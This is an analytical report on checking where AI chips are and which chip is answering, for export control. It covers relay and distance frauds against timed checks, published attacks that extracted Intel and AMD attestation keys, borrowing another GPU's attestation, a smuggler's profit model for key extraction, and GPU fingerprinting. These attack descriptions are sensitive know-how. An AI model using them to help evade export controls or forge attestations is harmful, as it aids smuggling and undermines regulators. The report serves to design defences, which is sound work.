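A location check can be fooled if the landmark times one message and checks the chip's identity in another. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer the timed message within 1 ms, and the real chip in Shenzhen can then sign the other message, which has no time limit. Both checks succeed, although neither device could have passed both. To prevent this, the timed reply must be one that only the chip could have produced.

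Cryptographers worked on this problem long before AI chips existed. In 1987 Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier described the relay attack, which *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) calls mafia fraud. The same paper uses distance fraud for a device that lies about its own distance. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, designed the first protocol against both. Applied to a chip, it has three stages:

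1. The chip picks a list of random secret bits, *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit at a time and times each reply. The chip returns the same bit if the matching secret bit is 0, and the opposite bit if it is 1.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of all the bits that went back and forth.

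Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so nearly all of the measured time is travel. A decoy near the landmark doesn't know the secret bits and has to guess each reply, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right. A distant chip that replies early to seem closer has to guess the verifier's bits, with the same odds. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) explains that the chance of getting through *n* rounds is (½)ⁿ. For 20 rounds, that is about one in a million.

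A relay could try to collect the chip's replies in advance by sending it guessed challenges. But the chip would then sign a record containing the guesses, and that record wouldn't match what the verifier sent.

Brands and Chaum left one attack unsolved, known as terrorist fraud. A dishonest device can give its secret bits to an accomplice near the verifier, let the accomplice answer the timed rounds, and then sign the record itself. This should be harder with an AI chip than with most devices, because the operator owns the chip but Nvidia writes its firmware and has no reason to make it release the bits. An operator who could read the bits out of the chip, or who had copied its private key, would pass every round with a decoy at the approved site.

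### How much distance can a slow signature hide?

Nvidia's attestation report does tie identity to time, since the chip signs the challenge itself. The difficulty is that the chip has to produce the whole report while the landmark's clock is running. The measured time is then travel plus computation, and Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an operator can hide extra travel if the computation time varies or if the operator can speed it up. (They make the point about physical fingerprints, which take seconds to compute.)

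A measurement of the computation time comes from tests of *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI models on protected hardware. Its developers ran 100 attestations of a server with an Nvidia H200 GPU. The mean time was 1.1611 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0313 seconds. Since everything ran on one machine, almost none of that was travel. The formula turns these times into distances:

| Source of uncertainty | Time | Distance it could hide |
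|---|---|---|
| The whole attestation | 1,161 ms | 116,110 km |
| One standard deviation | 31.3 ms | 3,130 km |
| Computing 2% faster than the verifier expects | 23.2 ms | 2,320 km |
| Standard error of the average of 100 attestations | 3.1 ms | 313 km |

The raw response time only places the chip within 116,110 km, almost three times the Earth's circumference, so a verifier would have to subtract the normal computation time to learn anything about the chip's location. A relay between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen adds at least 25 ms to each reply. This is less than one standard deviation of the response time, so a verifier could not reliably detect the relay from a single attestation.

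Averaging over 100 attestations would probably let the verifier detect the relay, which would raise the average by at least 25 ms, about eight times the standard error. But the operator could cancel out those 25 ms by making the computation just over 2% faster, for instance with a better processor in the host computer. The verifier would need to know the fastest time that any equipment could achieve, and the operator has a strong incentive to beat the verifier's estimate.

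These figures probably overstate the problem for the GPU alone. The time includes getting evidence from the server's main processor and checking all the evidence, though the setup skipped some of the checks. A GPU's own report might take less time and vary less, but the developers didn't time it separately. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. A delay of a second hardly matters for that purpose.

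A better design would do the slow work before the clock starts, as Brands and Chaum's protocol does. The chip could sign a commitment in advance and answer the timed challenge with a very quick calculation. For a country-level check, that calculation wouldn't have to be nearly as fast as flipping a bit, because a 1 ms variation in response time adds only 100 km of uncertainty. IAPS thinks a firmware update could probably add the necessary functions to the security modules in existing AI chips. Transformer reports that delay-based checks have already worked in a demonstration on H100s.

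### Where the landmarks go

The number of landmarks the verifier needs depends mostly on how close the approved sites are to restricted countries. The nearest large Chinese territory to Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away, so the verifier could clear any chip that replies to a landmark in the city within 18 ms. Gdansk is much harder because Kaliningrad is only about 100 km away, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in under 1 ms. The B200 test shows that ordinary network software can respond that fast over a good connection, but an attestation that takes a second is too slow.

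IAPS estimates that at most several dozen landmarks would cover the world. Western Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas would need only several each, while much of East Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each major city or subregion. IAPS very tentatively estimates that each server would cost $1,500–$3,000 to set up and $2,000–$6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 36 landmarks would cost $270,000–$810,000 over three years.

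Landmarks could also communicate by satellite, or be on satellites, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. That might make the measurements more accurate and secure, but chip owners would probably have to install antennas, and the verifier would have to pay for access to the satellites.

An operator who can't make a chip reply faster might instead attack the landmarks that time the replies. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Treating each circle as a strict limit on the chip's distance protects better against some false reports. If a landmark in Sydney falsely reports a 1 ms reply from a chip in Malaysia, its circle won't overlap with the others, and the verifier can discard that measurement, as Alpay and Alpay discarded their impossible probe.

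A false report from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would be much harder to spot, because it would match the operator's claim. The closest landmark gives the best evidence, so it is the one most worth corrupting. The verifier could reduce this risk by requiring fast replies from two or three nearby landmarks in buildings with different owners. IAPS also warns against relying on landmarks inside a country that wants to cheat, because its agents could physically access the servers.

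In designs where the chip measures how long known servers take to answer, the operator may also try to impersonate one of these landmarks. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the operator of a private data centre can set up machines with the same network addresses as Google's servers, and the chip will calculate that it is 5 ms away from Google. The chip and the servers therefore have to prove their identities to each other. Impersonating a landmark doesn't help the operator if the landmark does the timing instead.

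### Chips that do not answer

Some honest operators can't take part because their data centres are air-gapped. These centres have no connection to outside networks, usually for security, so outside landmarks can't reach their chips. The operator could open a narrow connection that carries only challenges and replies, but some owners would refuse. The verifier could instead put a landmark inside the building. A fast reply would then show only that the chips are near the landmark, and someone would have to check that nobody had moved the landmark along with them.

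Chips at an air-gapped site could also monitor one another. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, told Semiconductor Engineering about a system in which neighbouring machines keep exchanging messages and detect when one leaves. The system can show that the machines are together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. That would at least make it harder to sell off a few chips at a time between inspections.

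Chips can't respond while they are in boxes either, so Avellar and Grunewald note that response times give little visibility during shipping and storage. A smuggler could send chips to China straight from a warehouse, as prosecutors say happened with the Super Micro servers, before they had responded to any challenge. The verifier therefore needs to set a deadline for each chip's first response, counted from the day it was shipped.

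After that, the verifier should treat a reply that is too slow like no reply, because neither rules out that the chip is in China. If it penalized slow replies less, smugglers would send slow replies. An honest operator with a poor connection can pay for a better one or host a landmark nearby.

One missed daily check is only weak evidence that a chip has been smuggled. Suppose an honest operator has 10,000 chips at a site, and 1% of them are offline for maintenance on a typical day. An inspector who investigated each one would have 100 cases a day. If only 1 chip in 1,000 stays offline for more than a week, waiting a week cuts the list to 10, and a smuggled chip will still be on it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this kind of escalation, in which inspectors check response times first and follow up anomalies with a video check or a visit. The operator would have to show the unresponsive chip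 or explain what happened to it.

IAPS also mentions a harsher response, in which a chip slows down or stops working if it can't verify its location. A smuggled chip would then be of little use in China. But network faults would also harm honest owners. A broken undersea cable, for example, could disable thousands of legitimate chips at once. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that such proposals remain controversial because whoever can shut chips down remotely might misuse that power, or an outsider might gain access to it.

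## How hard is it to extract or misuse a chip's key?

Identity checks and timed location checks both assume that a chip's private key has never left the chip. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by GeoComply and a US advocacy group, the American Security Fund, describes the key in an advanced AI chip as "unextractable". The paper, which supports the bill of the same name, cites sources for many of its other claims but none for this one. GeoComply sells location technology, so it stands to gain if lawmakers believe the claim.

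An attacker doesn't always need that key. The table lists four things that could get a false answer past a verifier.

| What the attacker obtains | Access | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own identity key | The GPU itself | Probably a chip-analysis laboratory, unless the GPU has a flaw that software can exploit | A decoy that signs as that one GPU |
| The attestation key of the server's main processor (CPU) | The server and full control of its software | Electronics costing under $1,000 | False reports about the computer around the GPU |
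| A genuine answer from a GPU in another computer | A connection to that computer | An ordinary computer | A machine with no protected GPU passes as having one |
| A manufacturer's signing key | The manufacturer's own systems | No chip equipment | Valid certificates for chips that don't exist |

### TEE.fail

To do confidential computing, an Nvidia GPU must work with an Intel CPU that supports TDX or an AMD CPU that supports SEV, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Both technologies create a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated and encrypted part of the computer. Intel says the CPU's TEE provides the measurements and attestations needed to establish trust in the GPU. A customer who trusts the GPU is therefore also trusting a key in another company's chip.

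In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that they could steal that key. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory and its CPU and let them record the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

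In the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) reports that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. He says the attack takes about three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. A dishonest data-centre operator already controls the operating system and doesn't need to hide the equipment.

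The attack exploits a weakness in how these CPUs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used these patterns to recover the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestations. The machine had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. With the key, they could use any CPU to sign any report they liked.

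Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers but worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel processors as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6.

Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting any GPU's identity key. The keys they list came from Intel's attestation system, from software running on an AMD CPU, and from a server in a blockchain network. Their interposer would be hard to use on an H100 because the GPU's memory is inside the chip's package, with no slot for the interposer.

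A stolen Intel CPU key can't produce a GPU's signature, so it doesn't threaten a regulator that sends its own challenge to the GPU and checks the signature on its own computer. The regulator would be vulnerable if it relied on a program running on the operator's server, such as one that checked all the GPUs there and sent back a summary. An operator with a stolen CPU key could alter the program and still attest that it was the original.

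### Borrowing a genuine answer

The researchers got past Nvidia's attestation without any Nvidia key by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This works because Nvidia's report isn't tied to the virtual machine that is supposed to be using the GPU. "We don't even own a GPU to begin with," they wrote on their website, as Goodin quotes them. They ran two applications, a programming notebook and a chatbot interface, with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

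A draft at the IETF describes a joint result that would cover an Intel virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud and show that they belong together. This should make borrowing harder, though an operator with a stolen Intel key could presumably still forge the CPU's part.

Borrowing a genuine GPU's reply is less useful for deceiving a regulator than for deceiving a cloud customer. The customer checks only that a genuine GPU is present, so a reply from any genuine GPU will do. The regulator has a register and checks for a specific GPU, such as GPU 4,711. Each GPU's reply comes with a certificate for that GPU, so a reply from GPU 5,000 would fail. The operator would have to relay the reply from GPU 4,711 itself, wherever it now is. The defence against this relay attack is to time the reply.

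Timing a chip's replies is currently a weak defence against relaying, because an attestation takes about a second, which is long enough for a message to travel to China and back. A smuggler who can relay the real chip's answers has no reason to extract its key. Faster timed replies would stop the relay and make extraction worthwhile, so a regulator that introduces them should expect more attempts to steal keys.

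### What the chipmakers promise

AMD wrote in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigations because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP, the current version of its technology. Intel also said such attacks remain out of scope, and told Goodin that fully addressing them would add significantly to the cost of owning the hardware.

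Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but the researchers had just broken TDX and other protections. Goodin also found that Nvidia had advertised its technology as protecting against "anyone with physical access to the servers", although all three companies exclude physical attacks from what they promise.

Existing CPUs are unlikely to get a complete fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption with an update. Intel's earlier desktop chips used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel chose weaker encryption for its servers so that they could protect up to 1 TB. Almost a year after the disclosure, *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from such attacks, still described the fix as a change to the encryption hardware inside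 the CPU.

Chuang and colleagues report that some users have responded by checking that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or by accepting only listed CPUs in places they trust. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI systems without revealing their contents. It recommends running the audit on a neutral party's machines, such as a cloud provider's, so that a company with a reason to cheat doesn't have physical access to them.

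This is sensible advice for a cloud customer, but it is circular for a regulator. The regulator wants to use the chip's signature to find out where the chip is, but can trust the signature only if the chip is somewhere safe. The regulator also can't move the chip to a neutral host, because the party under suspicion bought it.

Nvidia defends against some physical interference. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, an attacker can unplug the GPU, replace its firmware, or read and alter the traffic between the GPU and the CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypting that connection as a safeguard against physical attacks on it. The threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU's package to probe its internal wiring or memory. It also doesn't guarantee that the GPU will stay available, so an operator who stops a GPU from responding hasn't broken any protection.

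When a manufacturer excludes an attack from its threat model, it hasn't undertaken to stop that attack, though the attack may still be difficult. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, argues that attacks such as TEE.fail confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. That is reasonable if the customer can choose a host with a reputation to protect. But an export regulator's main adversary is the host, so the exclusion leaves out most of what the regulator is worried about.

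### Reading the secret out of a chip

The closest published parallel to stealing a GPU's identity key is an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server CPUs. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the fused secret from which each CPU derives its attestation keys. The H100 GPU also derives its attestation key from a fused secret.

Shen and Qin used only software. They needed full control of the server, including the ability to replace its firmware, but they didn't have to open the machine. With the secret, they could forge valid reports for any firmware version, even versions AMD hadn't released. The attack permanently changed some of the processor's fuses, but the processor kept working.

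One of the attack's two variants also changes the secret itself, so that afterwards only the copy can sign as the original processor. This would hardly matter to a smuggler, who doesn't need the chip in China to respond to the regulator.

AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is in the permanent start-up code, which AMD can't change in processors it has already sold. Later generations of AMD processors have an extra check that blocks this attack.

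Shen and Qin describe an earlier attack, in 2021, in which Robert Buhren and colleagues extracted keys from three generations of AMD processors by disturbing the processor's voltage to get past its firmware checks. Such attacks usually require opening the server's case.

None of this proves that the H100 has a similar flaw. Its firmware and fuse controls are different, and Nvidia publishes too little about them for outsiders to judge. The H100's attestation key depends on the contents of the firmware, while AMD's depends on a version number. Shen and Qin suggest a design like Nvidia's as a defence against one variant of their attack, but it wouldn't help if somebody read the fused secret directly.

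A laboratory could try to extract a chip's key by opening the package and examining the circuits, or by measuring and disturbing the chip while it runs. Gu and colleagues consider opening a modern GPU technically challenging because its package has many layers and dense connections, and they warn of a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. However, a laboratory can practise on broken GPUs, and later attempts will probably cost less than the first.

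Calling the key "unextractable" is therefore too strong. A reseller without a laboratory may be unable to extract it, but Nvidia doesn't claim that the chip can resist everyone who owns it, and researchers have extracted comparable keys from Intel and AMD processors that were designed to protect them. On this evidence, extracting an H100's key would probably be difficult, but nobody outside Nvidia can say how difficult.

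### Stealing a manufacturer's key

Nvidia's certificates depend on signing keys that Nvidia keeps in its own systems. To steal them, a thief would need to break into those systems or recruit an employee, but might not need access to a GPU. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists the security of AMD's root keys among the things users must trust, and Nvidia's users must likewise trust that Nvidia's keys are secure.

Suppose someone steals the key Nvidia uses to certify individual GPUs. The thief can generate a thousand new identity keys on a laptop and certify each one as belonging to an H100. A verifier that accepts any GPU with valid certificates would accept all thousand.

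A regulator with a complete register of GPUs and their public keys would reject these false certificates. Invented GPUs wouldn't be in the register, and a false certificate for GPU 4,711 would contain a different public key from the one on record. With only serial numbers on record, the regulator couldn't detect that mismatch. Recording each chip's public key therefore makes this theft much less useful.

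Stealing the key that signs Nvidia's firmware could do more damage. A GPU loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but a thief with this key could sign their own firmware and get a GPU to run it. If that firmware ran on the processor that can read the identity key, it might copy the key out of one GPU after another without damaging any of them. The register would not help, because the copied keys would be genuine. In a similar attack, Shen and Qin first got the processor to run their own firmware and then obtained the secret.

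A secret shared by many machines is dangerous because an attacker only has to extract it from one. All Milan processors, for example, contain an identical key for decrypting firmware. In the TEE.fail experiments, Chuang and colleagues showed that attacking a single server was enough to get the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain whose validating servers all hold the same key. If the manufacturer generates each chip's identity key independently, extracting one reveals nothing about the others.

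### When does extraction pay?

A smuggler can normally use one identity key to impersonate only one chip, so diverting 1,000 GPUs requires 1,000 keys. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has used thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, which data centres outside China had installed, shown to inspectors and then dismantled. The buyer also needs GPUs that still work. If a laboratory destroys a GPU to extract its key, the smuggler can impersonate that GPU but can no longer sell it.

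An operator could get around this if some of its GPUs have already failed. Suppose GPU A fails and a laboratory manages to read its key. A decoy uses the key to answer as though A still worked. The operator then sells GPU B, reports B as dead, and hands over A's remains under B's serial number. The operator could hide one sale this way for each GPU that fails. To prevent this, the regulator would need a way to identify a dead chip without trusting its label.

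Most methods would fall somewhere between harmless and destructive. If a smuggler buys *N* chips, the profit is:

profit = *N* × ((1 − *p*) × *R* − *P* − *c*) − *F*

Here *p* is the chance that extraction destroys a chip, *R* is the resale price in China, *P* is the purchase price, *c* is the cost of each extraction, and *F* is the cost of developing the method. The following table assumes a purchase price of $30,000, a resale price of $45,000, a cost of $1,000 per extraction, and a development cost of $5 million. These numbers are invented but plausible.

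| Chance of destroying the chip | Average profit per chip, before development | Chips needed to recover $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14,000 | 358 |
| 10% | $9,500 | 527 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | $500 | 10,000 |
| 40% | −$4,000 | Never |

At these prices, the method makes money only if at least 69% of the chips still work afterward. The development cost per chip is small because smuggling happens on a large scale. The $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case cost as much as 17,000 chips at $30,000 each. Spread over that many chips, $5 million of development would add about $300 per chip.

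A software flaw like the one in the Milan processors would make extraction much more profitable. Almost every chip would survive, each extraction would cost little more than a technician's time, and someone else might already have paid for the development. For example, Shen and Qin have published their code, so others can repeat the attack without redoing the research.

Governments don't need to make a profit. If a state valued each chip at $90,000 because it couldn't get enough of them any other way, it could lose almost two-thirds of them to a clumsy method and still gain more value than it spent, not counting development costs. It might also develop a method for its own reasons and then share it with the traders who supply its chips.

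A smuggler with a laboratory in China has to extract the key before the regulator investigates why the chip has gone silent. The key is a short number, so the laboratory can send it back over the internet immediately. If the regulator waits a week before investigating a silent chip, and shipping takes three days, the laboratory has four days to extract the key. A shorter wait would make this harder but cause more false alarms. The regulator could also refuse to accept signatures from any chip that has been silent for more than a day until the chip passes a physical inspection.

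## Can a chip be recognised by its physical differences instead?

Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by a physical fingerprint instead of a key, because a laboratory that reads a GPU's key can load it onto a decoy but can't copy the GPU's manufacturing defects. They name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible tools for extracting keys.

A program running on the GPU produces the fingerprint by measuring how the GPU's parts behave. The GPU needs no extra components, and the verifier can start the program over a network. Some other physical fingerprints have to be read in person. SPIE's *AI-powered optical detection to thwart counterfeit chips* (2024) describes a method from Purdue University that embeds gold nanoparticles on a chip and photographs their random pattern through a microscope. A trained model detected 97.6% of the worst simulated tampering. A border inspector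 might use such a method, but it could not be used to check ten million GPUs every day.

### Why two chips of the same model differ

Nvidia's H100 design has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the GPU's calculations. Chips this large often have manufacturing defects, so Nvidia switches off the damaged parts, and the H100 it sells for large servers has 132 working SMs. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) points out that you can't tell from the number 132 which 12 are off.

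The pattern varies even among chips sold as identical. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) mapped how the working SMs are divided among eight groups on five H200s, which also have 132 working SMs each. Three of the chips had one group of 12 SMs, three groups of 16 and four groups of 18. The other two had different group sizes. Even chips with the same group sizes can have different SMs switched off.

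These patterns cannot tell every chip in a large fleet apart. SMs come in pairs, and if a factory could switch off any 6 of the 72 pairs, there would be about 156 million possible patterns. But there are 5 × 10¹³ ways to choose two chips from a fleet of ten million, so even if all patterns were equally likely, the two chips would have the same pattern in around 320,000 cases.

The working parts also differ in speed from chip to chip. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) compared GPUs of the same model at five large computing centres, using over 18,800 hours of data. Performance varied by 8% on average and by as much as 22%, and a few GPUs took up to 1.5 times as long as the typical one. According to *PAL* (2024), a paper on scheduling work on GPU clusters, slow GPUs stay slow across different days and times of day.

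A chip's overall speed would still be a poor fingerprint. It is a single number, so thousands of chips would have nearly the same value, and it also depends on cooling and power limits. Fingerprinting programs get more information by comparing many parts of the same chip.

Data also takes longer to reach an SM that is further from the memory. Jin, Rocca and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Real GPU NoC Characteristics* that these delays differ by up to about 70% within one Nvidia GPU. Every chip of a model has the same basic layout, so much of this variation identifies only the model. To recognise an individual chip, the program has to detect the switched-off SMs or the small differences in speed.

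### From web browsers to data centres

Chip designers used small differences in speed to identify chips long before anyone tried it on GPUs. In an arbiter PUF (physical unclonable function), for example, a circuit compares the delays along wires and transistors that are identical in the design but not in the finished chip. The designer has to build that circuit into the chip.

Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, applied the idea to ordinary GPUs. They wanted to know whether websites could track people this way, so they wrote a program that runs in a web browser. It tells the GPU to draw several points at once. One point needs a slow calculation and the others need almost none, so the total time depends on the speed of the unit that handles the slow point. The program repeats the drawing with a different slow point each round, and the list of total times is the fingerprint.

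In the laboratory, the researchers tested 88 devices in nine groups of similar hardware. One group was ten PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics cards. A classifier identified the right PC 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on the same ten PCs fell to 70% when the program used the main processor's clock instead of the GPU's.

The classifier might have been recognising some other part of the computer, so Laor and colleagues tested this on two PCs with graphics units built into their main processors. When they swapped the hard drives, the classifier still gave each processor the same label as before. They then put the drives back and swapped the processors, and the labels moved with the processors.

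Accuracy was much lower outside the laboratory, where volunteers ran the program on 2,550 devices over seven months. The classifier identified the right device 23–29% of the time when it had plenty of earlier measurements from each device. With only one to ten sets of measurements per device, it was right 5–9% of the time, which was still far better than guessing. Accuracy fell partly because there were more devices to tell apart. The volunteers were also using their computers during the measurements, restarting them and updating their browsers, and the researchers had to choose settings that worked on everyone's hardware.

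Newer browsers let websites use a GPU for general calculation as well as drawing, and later researchers turned to this instead. Laor and Oren (2025) used it in *LockedApart*, a faster version of their method. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, introduced AtomicIncrement, which picked the right device out of 500 with 70% accuracy. They collected over 2 million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various conditions.

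### A race to a counter

Tee and Happel adapted AtomicIncrement for data-centre GPUs. Their program sets up a counter that every SM can access. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each SM waits briefly, then reads the counter and adds 1 to it. The hardware lets only one thread do this at a time, so the number a thread reads shows its place in the order. Another GPU running the same program produces a different order.

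The program takes a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits. The verifier sends a new seed as the challenge for each check, so saved answers are useless. Tee and Happel tested 8 GPUs with 16 seeds each and found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

To compare two fingerprints, the verifier takes the difference between them at each position, ignores the minus signs, and adds up the results:

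*d* = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ|

In a simplified example, each GPU has only four SMs and the race has one round. At enrolment, seed 58 gave 2, 0, 3, 1 on GPU A and 1, 3, 0, 2 on GPU B. The verifier now sends seed 58 and gets back 2, 1, 3, 0. The distance from A's record is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the distance from B's is 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the reply probably came from A. Real fingerprints cover all the SMs over many rounds.

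A verifier can check a signature on any challenge using only the public key. With a fingerprint, the verifier can't calculate the right answer, so it must have measured that GPU with that seed before the sale. It must also keep the unused seeds secret, or the operator could record the answers in advance.

This makes enrolment slow. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel kept eight runs per seed as the record. Using one seed a day for five years would require 1,825 seeds, which would take almost 12 hours to measure on each GPU. For ten million GPUs, that adds up to 13,400 GPU-years. Keeping one run per seed would cut the work to an eighth but make the records less reliable.

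### The test on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through vast.ai, a cloud marketplace, and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the enrolment record and two as later checks. They compared each check with every enrolled run that used the same seed, and counted the match as correct if the closest run came from the same GPU as the check. They repeated this for the different ways of dividing the ten runs.

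A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3–99.5%. Most runs from the same GPU were close together, but occasionally one was far from the rest. Tee and Happel therefore also tried running the program twice and using the run that more closely matched an enrolled fingerprint, which identified the right GPU every time, with an interval of 98.5–100%.

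This is the most relevant test so far for AI chips, because all 24 GPUs were the same model, and it is a model that smugglers want. The test also needed only the distance formula, not a trained classifier. But the intervals can easily give too much confidence. They are about as wide as they would be for 480 independent single checks and 240 independent pairs, but all the checks came from the same 24 GPUs. The intervals describe how reliably the method recognises those GPUs again. A 25th GPU might closely resemble one of them, and repeating the test on the first 24 would not show this.

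The test also can't rule out that the program was partly recognising the server around each GPU. Laor and colleagues dealt with this by swapping processors between PCs. Tee and Happel, who were renting their GPUs by the hour, report no equivalent test. They also say they improved the program by trial and error and don't understand in detail what happens inside the chip, so it is hard to predict which changes would alter a fingerprint.

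Tee did the work as part of a fellowship at Pivotal Research, and Happel is affiliated with the company TamperSec. They describe the program as a proof of concept and have published the code and data, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### Maps of memory delays

To record the fingerprint alongside their location tests, Alpay and Alpay had one SM at a time read from a set of memory locations while the program counted clock cycles (ticks of the GPU's clock). This produced a map of how long each SM takes to reach each location. The SMs never race each other, so the times vary very little from one run to the next.

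Alpay and Alpay checked this on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for PCs. They kept it fully loaded for six hours and made a map about once a minute, 358 in total. The median variation in an SM's delay was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. The paper gives two values for the lowest correlation between the first map and a later one, 0.999798 and 0.999729. The discrepancy makes no practical difference because both values are very close to 1, which would mean that the maps had exactly the same shape.

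They then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. They took each SM's list of delays, removed differences in overall speed, and looked for the most similar list among all the others. For all 358 SMs on the two cards, that list came from the same card.

This complete separation is little evidence that the method could distinguish two H100s, because the two cards were different products. One has 170 working SMs and the other has 188, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting SMs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their test doesn't show that the method can separate cards of the same model, and they leave that to other work.

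*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports a test using much the same method on two L40s, a data-centre GPU with 142 working SMs. The cards' average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63. After the researchers removed the difference in averages, a typical SM's delay still differed between the cards by about 12 cycles, roughly 2,000 times the measurement noise. A classifier told the cards apart every time.

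Alpay and Başaran think the differences probably come from both switched-off SMs and manufacturing variation. Which contributes more matters because switched-off SMs may allow few distinct patterns. The L40's design has 144 SMs, two of which are off. If those two always form a pair, there are only 72 possible patterns, so any 73 cards would include at least two with the same one. The cards also number their working SMs consecutively, so a gap in a different place shifts all the later numbers. This could lower the correlation between two maps even if the silicon were otherwise identical. Two cards are too few to show how much cards with the same SMs switched off would still differ.

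The L40 result may not apply directly to the chips that matter most for export control. According to earlier measurements that Alpay and Başaran cite, an SM's average delay on the A100 and H100 is about the same wherever it is on the chip, and differences appear only in the delays between particular SMs and particular parts of the memory. A fingerprint for those chips would need the full map, because the averages would be of little use.

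### Recognising the model

Alpay and Alpay also used memory delays to identify a GPU's model. For this test, the program bypasses the fast memory that keeps copies of recent data, so the time depends on where in the main memory the data is stored. Three generations of Nvidia data-centre GPUs gave different results:

| GPU | Structure found from the delays | Extra delay to reach the other half |
|---|---|---|
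| V100 | One memory system for all 80 SMs | None |
| H200 | Two halves with 66 SMs each | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two pieces of silicon with 74 SMs each | 30 cycles |

Rounding errors provide a similar signal. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring the small errors that build up in a long calculation. These errors differ between GPU designs but are the same for every GPU of one model, so they cannot identify an individual chip. In this proposal, that limitation is acceptable because it allows work to move between GPUs of the same model.

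Checking a chip's model would catch an operator who had sold an H200 and used an old V100 to respond to the verifier in its place. It would also catch a cloud company that billed a customer for a B200 but supplied a cheaper chip. It wouldn't catch an operator who had sold five of ten registered H200s and used the remaining five to respond for all ten. To detect that, the verifier has to distinguish one H200 from another.

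### How many errors would a large fleet produce?

There were no errors in the paired runs, but the confidence interval allows an error rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a verifier that made ten million GPU checks a day would have 150,000 daily errors to sort out. The true rate could be far lower, but a test with 24 GPUs is too small to show that.

Tee and Happel's accuracy figures also measure a different task from the one a verifier would normally perform. They show how often the closest match among 24 GPUs is the right one. This task, called identification, would be useful to a customs officer who had seized a GPU and wanted to know which one it was. In a daily check, the verifier has to accept or reject the operator's claim that the reply comes from, say, GPU 4,711, which is called verification.

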